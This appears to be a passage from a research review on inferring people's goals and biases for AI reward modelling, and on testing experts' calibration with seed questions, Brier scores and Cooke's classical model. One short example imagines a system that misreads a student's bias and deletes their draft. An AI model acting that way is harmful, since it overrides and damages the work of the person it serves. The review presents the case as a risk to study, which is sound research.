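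Asking what an expert would say on reflection comes closest to judging her by her own goals. But reflection does not always lead to one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. Reflection can also leave a bias in place, as with the estate agents who denied that the listed price had influenced them.

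### Two doctors who make the same choices

Suppose a doctor orders a test whenever

believed risk × value of catching the disease ≥ cost of the test

Let the test cost 1, so that the value of a catch is a multiple of that cost. Her records show that she orders the test for every patient whose true risk is 2% or more. At least two kinds of doctor would do this:

- The mistaken doctor overestimates every risk fivefold. She believes that a patient with a 2% risk has a 10% risk, and she values a catch at 10 times the cost of the test. For that patient, 0.10 × 10 = 1.
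- The cautious doctor knows that the risk is 2% and values a catch at 50 times the cost. For the same patient, 0.02 × 50 = 1.

Both doctors make the same choice for every patient, because the overestimate multiplied by the value is 50 for each of them. We can infer only this product from their choices. Changing the price of the test would not tell the doctors apart, because if it cost three times as much, both would start testing at a true risk of 6%.

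If a system only copied these choices, the difference between the doctors would not matter. It matters once the system applies the doctor's goal to new information. Suppose a clinic adds an accurate risk calculator, and 1,000 patients turn out to have a risk of exactly 5%. Testing them all costs 1,000 and finds 50 cases. Finding those cases is worth 500 by the mistaken doctor's values, a net loss of 500, and 2,500 by the cautious doctor's, a net gain of 1,500. If a developer takes the mistaken doctor for the cautious one, the system will test all 1,000 patients, though she would not have tested them had she known their risk. With the opposite error, the system will test none of them, though the cautious doctor would have wanted them tested.

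Ordinary reward modelling uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats any consistent pattern in people's choices as a pattern in the reward. By default, it therefore treats a doctor's consistently cautious choices as a preference for caution rather than the result of a mistaken belief.

The five standards differ in whether they can tell the doctors apart:

| Check | Mistaken doctor | Cautious doctor |
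|---|---|---|
| Known answers: ask her the risk for patients known to be at 2% | Answers 10% | Answers 2% |
| Later outcomes: follow up the patients at her threshold | 2% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
| Consistency: show her the same patients again | Same choices | Same choices |
| Colleagues: compare her with doctors who start testing at 5% | Tests more than they do | Tests more than they do |
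| Reflection: tell her that the risk is 2% | Stops testing these patients | Carries on testing them |

Known answers and reflection distinguish the mistaken doctor from the cautious one because they reveal what each one believes. Outcomes can do this too if the doctor has estimated the risk as a number, because an estimate of 10% can be compared with an observed rate of 2%. Without that estimate, outcomes show only that few of her tests find anything, which the cautious doctor would consider acceptable.

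Published lists of biases do not settle whether an expert has a mistaken belief or a different goal. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) sorts biases by stage of decision-making, with separate groups for misinterpreting information and assigning value. It classes risk aversion as a bias in assigning value, but the cautious doctor might well object that her risk aversion is not a bias.

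### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The two doctors are one example of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. The person's policy, π, is a rule for what they do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce this policy, which is written p(R) = π.

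The theorem has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p that can produce π at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. The first half holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π, so it outputs π for any R. The second half only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π.

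So any goal is compatible with any behaviour if the observer knows nothing about how the person reasons. Watching for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This makes the problem worse than the more familiar ambiguities in inferring rewards. Some of those are harmless, such as not knowing where zero lies on the reward scale, and an observer could resolve others by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

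Three extreme explanations fit every person who has ever lived. Applied to the doctor, they are:

- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option by her own standards, and her goal is to avoid doing everything she does.

An observer who acts on the wrong explanation can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so observing the person cannot rule that one out.

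### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists deal with silly ones, does not rule these out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of.

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the person.
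2. Apply the planner to the reward function. This takes a very short extra piece of program, and the result is the policy π.
3. Build one of the extreme explanations from π. This is also short. For example, the goal of "doing exactly what she does" needs only a rule that gives 1 to the action π chooses and 0 to all others.
4. The extreme explanation is therefore longer than the simplest one by at most a small constant.

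The extreme explanations are therefore always among the simplest. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, for a similar reason. If we reverse the reward function in any explanation that fits, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program. Describing a doctor as wanting to catch the disease and being fairly good at it is thus about as complex as describing the same doctor as wanting to miss it and being equally bad at that.

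Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They mention an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The extreme explanations treat behaviour as a single block and don't need this detail. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because if a goal and its opposite are about equally simple, simplicity gives no basis for choosing between them.

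The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character and every other one is extremely long, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Anyone designing a language to make the right explanation short would already have to know that explanation. They also show that counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem.

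### Assumptions that make the inference possible

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, because they cannot be learned from observation alone.

One possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money, she has relied on the odds. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she has relied on his confidence and expects to lose. Calling fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites. The steps of her reasoning would distinguish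 the two goals, because a player who estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good wants the money. This works only if the observer knows what each step means.

Asking the doctor to estimate the risk gives the developer limited evidence of what she believes. Her estimate is also behaviour, so in principle the theorem covers it too. A doctor might say 10% to justify tests she orders for fear of being sued. The developer therefore has to assume that experts mostly report what they believe.

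Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, set out three further assumptions:

- The person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This achieves little by itself, since someone could pursue the opposite goal equally badly on every task.
- The person is close to rational. This excludes opposite goals. However, it also favours the cautious doctor over the mistaken one, because the cautious doctor makes no errors at all. A developer who relies on it will tend to explain a real bias away as an unusual goal.
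- The developer already knows what the person wants on some tasks.

Known goals do the most for detecting bias. Suppose the developer shows the doctor patients whose risk a trusted source has already stated, and she starts testing at a stated 10%. She therefore values a catch at 10 times the cost. Since she starts at a true risk of 2% on ordinary patients, she must be overestimating risk fivefold. (This takes for granted that she believes the stated figures and cares equally about both groups.)

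Testing experts on questions with known answers relies on the same assumption, that the expert wants to answer correctly. The developer therefore attributes a consistent error to her beliefs or reasoning. That would be wrong if she had another aim. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues may have had one when claiming certainty paid more than admitting doubt.

### Modelling particular weaknesses

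Evans and colleagues tried to infer a person's goals and biases together by specifying two possible weaknesses in advance. The person may have false beliefs, and may discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means dividing a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. If k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. When both rewards are 30 days further away, $110 on day 31 is worth $3.44 and $100 on day 30 is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110.

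The paper's test case is a person walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the cafe. Both may prefer the cafe. The paper calls Alice naive, because she does not foresee that she will give in, and Beth sophisticated, because she foresees that she would give in if she passed the shop. Given the route, the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error is.

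Often several combinations of beliefs and preferences remain plausible. If Beth's route passes a noodle shop that is closed, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. As in the doctor's case, a false belief and a different preference can lead to the same behaviour.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with people in three experiments. In one, 120 people had already seen two trips that suggested the walker preferred the cafe, and they knew the walker had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both their explanations and the program's calculations.

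In the third experiment, 50 people watched someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, whereas a version that left out time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues report that 54% of participants, plus or minus 7 points, thought the person preferred the cafe, so the result is compatible with an even split. Still, it shows that many people do not equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most.

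The experiments measure the program's success by its agreement with human judges, which is the peer standard. If people share a mistaken theory of temptation, a program that agrees with them will be mistaken too. Evans and colleagues call finding an alternative to this standard a priority. The program is also limited to finding biases its designers thought of.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to remove that limitation by training a neural network to learn the planner from examples. They illustrate the danger of assuming the wrong bias with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A system that attributed the behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night,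 and delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven of the squares in each. One demonstrator was perfectly rational, five had a bias, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The overconfident demonstrator overestimated the chance of each move's most likely result, and so took short routes past dangerous squares. Each method inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. Its score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

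| Method | Average over all 12 | Overconfident | Overconfident and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a rational demonstrator | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Assume a rational but noisy demonstrator | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Learn the bias from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Learn bias and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
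| Learn bias and rewards together, with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming one. The benefit is less clear for overconfidence. Assuming full rationality worked well when there was no noise, and knowing the true rewards for 7,000 demonstrations did not produce the best score in either column. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming rationality is enough when the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because that square's location is most of what a planner needs to know. The task therefore provides little evidence about work where the expert's job is to estimate risk.

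The bottom row illustrates the theorem. When nothing tied the planner to rationality, the inferred rewards were nearly useless. Yet this version predicted 72.8% of the overconfident demonstrator's moves on new grids, compared with 63.7% for the version that started from a rational planner. A developer who chose by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version that had learned almost nothing about the goal.

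Shah and colleagues are cautious about their own method. For a rational demonstrator, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%, so using an approximate planner lost them much of what they gained by learning the bias. But when the same demonstrator was noisy, the exact calculation scored only 8.7%, while the network scored 91.4%. The whole study was simulated, because nobody knows real people's true rewards, which are needed to score the results.

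### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A known bias can make a person's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality and measured how well an observer who knew the exact bias could infer their rewards. In small random decision problems, seven of the eight could reveal more about the rewards than perfect rationality did, if the bias was the right strength and the observer had enough data. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

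Optimism, an exaggerated belief in good outcomes, did best in those problems. Another of their tests, on a small grid, shows why. A rational walker near a hole steps away from it whichever reward she prefers, while an optimist risks heading for the larger reward and so reveals which one it is.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulation, where the driver had one of four reward settings. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four settings, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one they had. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake. The observer typically gave the true setting a probability of 50% when drivers planned three steps ahead, 44% at five steps, and 25% at seven, the same as guessing among the four. These probabilities are converted from the paper's measure of error.

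Even random errors by a rater can help show how much better one answer is than another. A perfectly reliable rater always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly or much better, so her choices show only which answer is better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a rater picks the better answer 60% of the time in one comparison and 95% in another, the gap in quality is larger in the second.

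The benefit disappears when the observer assumes the wrong bias. Treating a systematically biased person as rational but noisy, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But an approximate model was often good enough. Observers who knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than those who assumed noise, and so did observers who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, though they have not tried this with real people. A more practical step for a developer with expert data is to identify the kind of bias, which is worthwhile even if its exact size remains unknown.

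### How accurate the model of the person must be

No developer will ever have a perfect model of an expert, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small or disastrous errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that both can happen.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of human behaviour, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for this person, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. Real people's biases are unlikely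 to depend on which actions were recorded, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for one option rises, an option that has become less attractive may not become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead them to choose vanilla. Then

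expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here c measures how strongly the condition holds, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the assumed model. D measures how badly the model predicts the behaviour and is zero when the two match. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the inferred reward is typically off by no more than 0.2. Halving D lowers that limit to about 0.14.

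The bound supports the claim that better models of people give better rewards, but it can be too loose to show how good the rewards are. Hong and colleagues also bound D for short-sighted people. They represent short-sightedness with a discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true factor of 0.9, their formula guarantees only that D is below 900. For comparison, with five actions, the divergence between a person who always picks the same action and a model that guesses at random is 1.6.

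In experiments, however, reward errors grew more slowly than the divergence when simulated people overestimated their control or thought only of the near future. Hong and colleagues then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation of human play, the error in the inferred location fell, with no sudden failures.

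This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and ten people playing a game are very different from a panel of specialists. The bound is also hard to use in practice because D compares the person with the model at the true reward, which the developer does not know. A model that treats the mistaken doctor's beliefs as accurate predicts all her choices if it assumes she values a catch at 50. At her true value of 10, the same model is wrong about every patient between 2% and 10%. The developer could not tell from her choices alone that D was large. Hong and colleagues could measure D because they knew where the landing pad was.

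### Known answers in recent work on preference data

These studies mostly concern people moving through a game or a grid. Horter and colleagues study the same question in preference pairs for language models. They assume that people have true preferences and that bias can obscure them in the preferences people express. They use a language model to estimate the probability that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, then adjust the rationality parameter β separately for each comparison, so that comparisons with higher estimates count less.

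They use known answers as the standard. Their questions come from two collections designed to provoke biases, one with 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including overconfidence, and one with 30,000 test cases. They pair an unbiased response with a biased one for each question. The raters are simulated and, by default, prefer the biased response three times out of four.

For some types of bias, the language model acting as judge consistently mistook the unbiased response for the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this with 20 labelled examples per bias, reversing the judge's verdicts where necessary. So few examples were enough because the labels already identified the unbiased response. When two physicians disagree over whether a frightened patient should hear every remote possibility, no such label exists, and anyone who writes one is deciding what the physicians should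 want.

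## Measuring overconfidence with questions whose answers are known

When a developer already has the right answers, testing an expert for overconfidence is mostly arithmetic. The expert answers a set of questions and states how sure she is of each answer, and the developer compares her confidence with her record. Researchers call these seed questions or calibration questions. The procedure has four steps:

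1. Choose seed questions from the expert's own field, in the format of the work she will do later. The developer must have the answers, or expect them soon, and the expert must not.
2. Ask her for a probability with each answer or, where the answer is a quantity, for a range.
3. Score her answers for calibration and for how much they tell the developer.
4. Decide whether to use her judgements, and how much weight to give them against other experts'.

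### Choosing and asking the questions

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise against general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice. Experts do no better on these than other people, and their scores do not predict how well they will do in their own field. Better questions come from forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual subgroups of existing data. In one study they describe, nine specialists on the Great Lakes answered 13 questions about 2006 figures, such as fish catches and days spent angling, that US agencies published later.

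Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, add that a seed question should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert could not reasonably form a view. They prefer questions about the future to questions about the past, and want at least two people who know the field to review the set. For preference pairs, a developer could take sound answers, plant an error in a copy of each, and ask the rater which version is better and how sure she is.

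The form of the question also affects overconfidence. In many studies, experts give a range at a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%. Hemming and colleagues instead ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and only then how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth. They report that this reduces overconfidence. But if a developer tests experts with this format and then collects training data with the fixed-confidence format, some of those who passed will give ranges that are too narrow.

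Ranges are worth asking for even if the developer only wants a single figure. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared two ways of pooling a panel's estimates while giving every expert equal weight. Across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave typical errors 46% larger than combining their full distributions and taking the middle of the result. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, whereas the middle of the combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200.

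### Scoring stated probabilities

A physician says she is 90% sure of each of her answers to 40 questions and gets 28 right, which is 70%. The standard error of her success rate is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 40, or about 7 points, so the 95% interval for her true rate runs from about 56% to 84%. Bad luck is a poor explanation for her result because this interval excludes 90%. The size of her overconfidence is much less certain and could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 points.

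Experts rarely give the same confidence every time. The physician might have answered 120 questions in all:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 75% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

A calibration curve plots the last column against the first. A perfectly calibrated expert's curve follows the diagonal, where confidence equals the share right, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. All three of her points are below it. But with 40 answers each, they could be off by about 15 percentage points, and only the one at 90% is clearly below the diagonal by itself. Her overall average is stronger evidence, because her accuracy was 60%, give or take about 9 percentage points, and her mean confidence was 75%.

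The Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used, reduces the record to a single number. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An expert who always says 50%, which conveys no information about which answers are right, scores 0.25. The physician's score of 0.2575 is slightly worse.

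The score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share right at that level. Hers is (0.10² + 0.15² + 0.20²)/3, or 0.0242.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall. It rewards an expert for being right more often when she is more confident. Hers is (0.10² + 0 + 0.10²)/3, or 0.0067.
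- Uncertainty is the overall share right times the share wrong, here 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. It depends on how difficult she finds the questions.

A developer can correct the first part by treating her stated confidence levels of 60%, 75% and 90% as 50%, 60% and 70%. If the pattern held on new questions, her score would fall to 0.2333. Relabelling cannot fix poor resolution, because it does not help separate her right answers from her wrong ones.

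The Brier score also gives experts a reason to be honest. If an expert believes she has a chance q of being right, her expected score for stating f is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which is lowest when f equals q. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. The payment scheme in the study by Wen and colleagues was not strictly proper, because it rewarded students for claiming certainty when they thought they had an even chance of being right.

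Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object to adding up scores of this kind. If someone gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses, her total is the same whether it lands heads 50 times or 100 times. But the parts of the score differ, because the whole 0.25 is uncertainty with 50 heads and calibration error with 100 heads. The total alone doesn't show a developer this difference, so it is useful to report all three parts.

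### Scoring ranges with Cooke's classical model

For ranges, the simplest measure is the hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. A calibrated expert who gives ten 90% ranges should miss about once. According to Colson and Cooke, such an expert would miss three or more times with probability 0.07, four or more with probability 0.01, and five or more with probability 0.002.

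A hit rate doesn't show when an expert's ranges contain the truth but their middle estimates are nearly always too low, and experts can raise it by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Roger Cooke, a mathematician formerly at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model to deal with both problems. His *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formulas.

For each quantity, the expert gives three values: one she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These quantiles divide the number line into four bins. If she is calibrated, true values should fall into the bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s be the shares that actually do, over N questions. The test statistic is

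T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

T is zero when s matches p and grows as they diverge. For a calibrated expert with many independent questions, T follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the fourth share is determined by the other three. An expert's statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least as large as hers.

Take an expert with ten questions whose true values fall into the bins in shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Each outer bin contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or 0.538, and each inner bin 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or −0.162. The four add up to 0.751, and multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives a T of about 15.0. Her statistical accuracy is then about 0.002. Six of her ten 90% ranges missed. Other patterns give very different scores:

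| True values in the four bins | What the pattern suggests | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | The best possible with ten questions | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Ranges possibly too wide | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 0, 2, 8, 0 | Middle estimates too low | 6.0 | 0.11 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | Ranges far too narrow | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The second row shows how little the score does about underconfidence. An expert could give enormous ranges for everything and still get 0.55. The model's second measure, informativeness, is there to stop this:

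I = average over questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the width of bin k as a share of a background range, which covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If the background range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. An expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 has a range half as wide and scores about twice as much, 1.15. Because the background range depends on everyone's answers, these scores are only comparable within one panel.

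An expert's weight in the panel is her statistical accuracy times her informativeness, or zero if her accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off at which the weighted panel itself scores best on the seed questions. Accuracy varies far more than informativeness, so it largely determines the weight, and narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration. An expert with an accuracy of 0.83 and an informativeness of 0.55 gets about 200 times the weight of one with an accuracy of 0.002 and an informativeness of 1.15.

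Most specialists do badly on this measure. Cooke reports that only 140 of 530 experts in studies since 2006 had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. A developer who required experts to pass that threshold would turn away about three in four, and nobody would have passed in about a fifth of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke reviewed in 2018. On the Great Lakes panel, scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and the cut-off left only two of the nine experts with any weight. Colleagues' opinions are no substitute for the test, because in studies that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' rankings of each other correlated with experience and publications but not with performance.

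Statistical accuracy measures the strength of the evidence about an expert's overconfidence, not the size of the overconfidence. The score falls as the number of questions grows, even if the expert's shares stay the same. If the expert who scored 0.002 had produced the same shares on 20 questions, her score would have been about one in a million, although her ranges would have been no worse. Cooke corrects for this by scoring everyone as if they had answered the same number of questions. A developer deciding how far to trust an expert also needs the plain hit rate.

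### Whether performance weights help on new questions

Performance weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on questions whose answers can't be checked. The early evidence could not establish this. In 44 of 45 studies carried out by 2006, the performance-weighted panel outscored an equally weighted one, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used Cooke's own formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights.

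Researchers seldom learn the true values for the questions that matter, so they test performance weights by splitting the seed questions. In their 2017 paper, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the panels on the remaining 20%, and averaged over all such splits. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen with probability 0.001 if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies and found that performance weights did better in 42.

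The weighted panels had a higher product of statistical accuracy and informativeness because their ranges were narrower. On new questions, their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Weighting therefore improved precision but reduced calibration somewhat, which is a slight drawback for a developer worried about overconfidence. The loss is small, though, given that a perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5 and individual experts' accuracy scores often differ by a factor of ten thousand.

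Other tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen, who first raised the question, removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that chance could easily produce. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng ran the same test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant advantage when they later used 40 studies.

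Colson and Cooke reply that removing single questions is unfair to performance weights, using a coin as an example. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, and the weighted forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast chance of tails on the missing toss falls to 32%. If a head is removed instead, the forecast chance of heads falls to 32%. Removing a toss therefore always shifts the forecast away from that toss's actual result. The argument is sound, but the example uses a simpler kind of weight than Cooke's and does not show how large the effect was in Clemen's data. Colson and Cooke also found that Lin and Cheng's figures differed widely from published ones.

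Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable studies, which matters, although the data are public. Hemming and colleagues, who had no stake in the method, found that the weights improved pooled predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, but saw "no a-priori guarantee" that they would do so elsewhere. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts is worthwhile. A reply with the same title objected that they had not used the published performance data. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids.

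An expert's weight can change completely depending on which seed questions are used. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% of the panel's total.

Cooke and colleagues provide better evidence that experts really differ. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, which should make no difference if good and bad scores are due to luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffles. Luck alone would produce about two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might be enough to explain the results in about a fifth of panels. The comparison cannot separate a lasting skill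 from something that affected an expert throughout one session, such as misunderstanding what a 5% quantile is.

A developer can therefore have some confidence in excluding experts who fail badly, but much less confidence in the exact weights given to the rest. A similar pattern appears when the experts are language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) weighted the answers of several models by their results on seed questions. Majority voting was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights became more useful when the pool included unreliable models.

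### Whether confidence tracks correctness

Calibration does not show whether an expert can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. An expert who gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't show which 30 answers to discard. A second expert with the same score might state 99% confidence whenever she is right and 95% whenever she is wrong. She is overconfident by about 28 points on average, but a developer who discovered the pattern could remove every error.

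Resolution, in the Brier score, captures part of this, but it also depends on how accurate the expert is. Psychologists have a measure that allows for accuracy, taken from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. It begins with ordinary skill. Let a rater judge whether claims written by an AI system are sound, with a hit rate H (the share of sound claims she calls sound) and a false-alarm rate F (the share of flawed claims she calls sound). Her sensitivity is

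d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With H at 80% and F at 30%, d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, or 1.37. A rater who guesses has a d′ of zero.

Meta-d′ measures the sensitivity of her confidence on the same scale as d′. If her confidence reflected all the evidence behind her verdicts, d′ would determine how much more often she was right when confident than when hesitant. Researchers work backwards from her actual confidence ratings to find the d′ at which an ideal rater would have produced them, and that value is her meta-d′. If it is 0.68, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is about 0.5, which means her confidence is only about half as sensitive as her verdicts. A ratio near 1 means her confidence reflects nearly all the evidence behind her verdicts. Dividing by d′ lets researchers compare raters who differ in skill.

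Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems have begun to take an interest in such measures. AISI's agenda includes finding ways to use human metacognition, people's awareness of how reliable their own judgements are. For example, a human judge could watch two AI systems argue opposite sides of a debate, then name a winner, mark each claim as true or false and say how sure she is of each answer. A single debate would then supply many measurements, and the developer could see which arguments led to confident mistakes. This is still a proposal. It would work only for debates on settled questions, where someone can check the judge's answer on each claim. The standard calculation also ignores how claims within a debate depend on each other.

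The ratio should supplement a calibration curve because it does not measure overconfidence. The expert who answered 99% and 95% would score very well on it. It also becomes erratic when d′ is close to zero, which is likely on the hard material for which developers hire experts, and it needs many more answers than the ten or so in a typical Cooke panel.

### When the measurement misleads

Seed questions can misrepresent the expert's real work even when they come from the right field. Besides being settled where the real questions are open, they may be related to each other. If a panel estimates ten figures for the same unusual year, one surprise can count against every expert ten times. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated this and found that a test meant to fail 5% of calibrated experts could fail up to 68%. He estimates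 that in three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Adding more questions of the same kind helps less and less. On Calleo's assumptions, if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more evidence than about 15 independent ones. His simplest correction divides the test statistic by the factor by which the questions overstate the evidence. With a factor of 2, the T of 15.0 would fall to 7.5, giving that expert a statistical accuracy of about 0.06, enough to pass at 5%. Calleo warns that conclusions about individual experts depend on how the analyst describes the dependence between questions. It is safer to draw seed questions from different years, places and sources.

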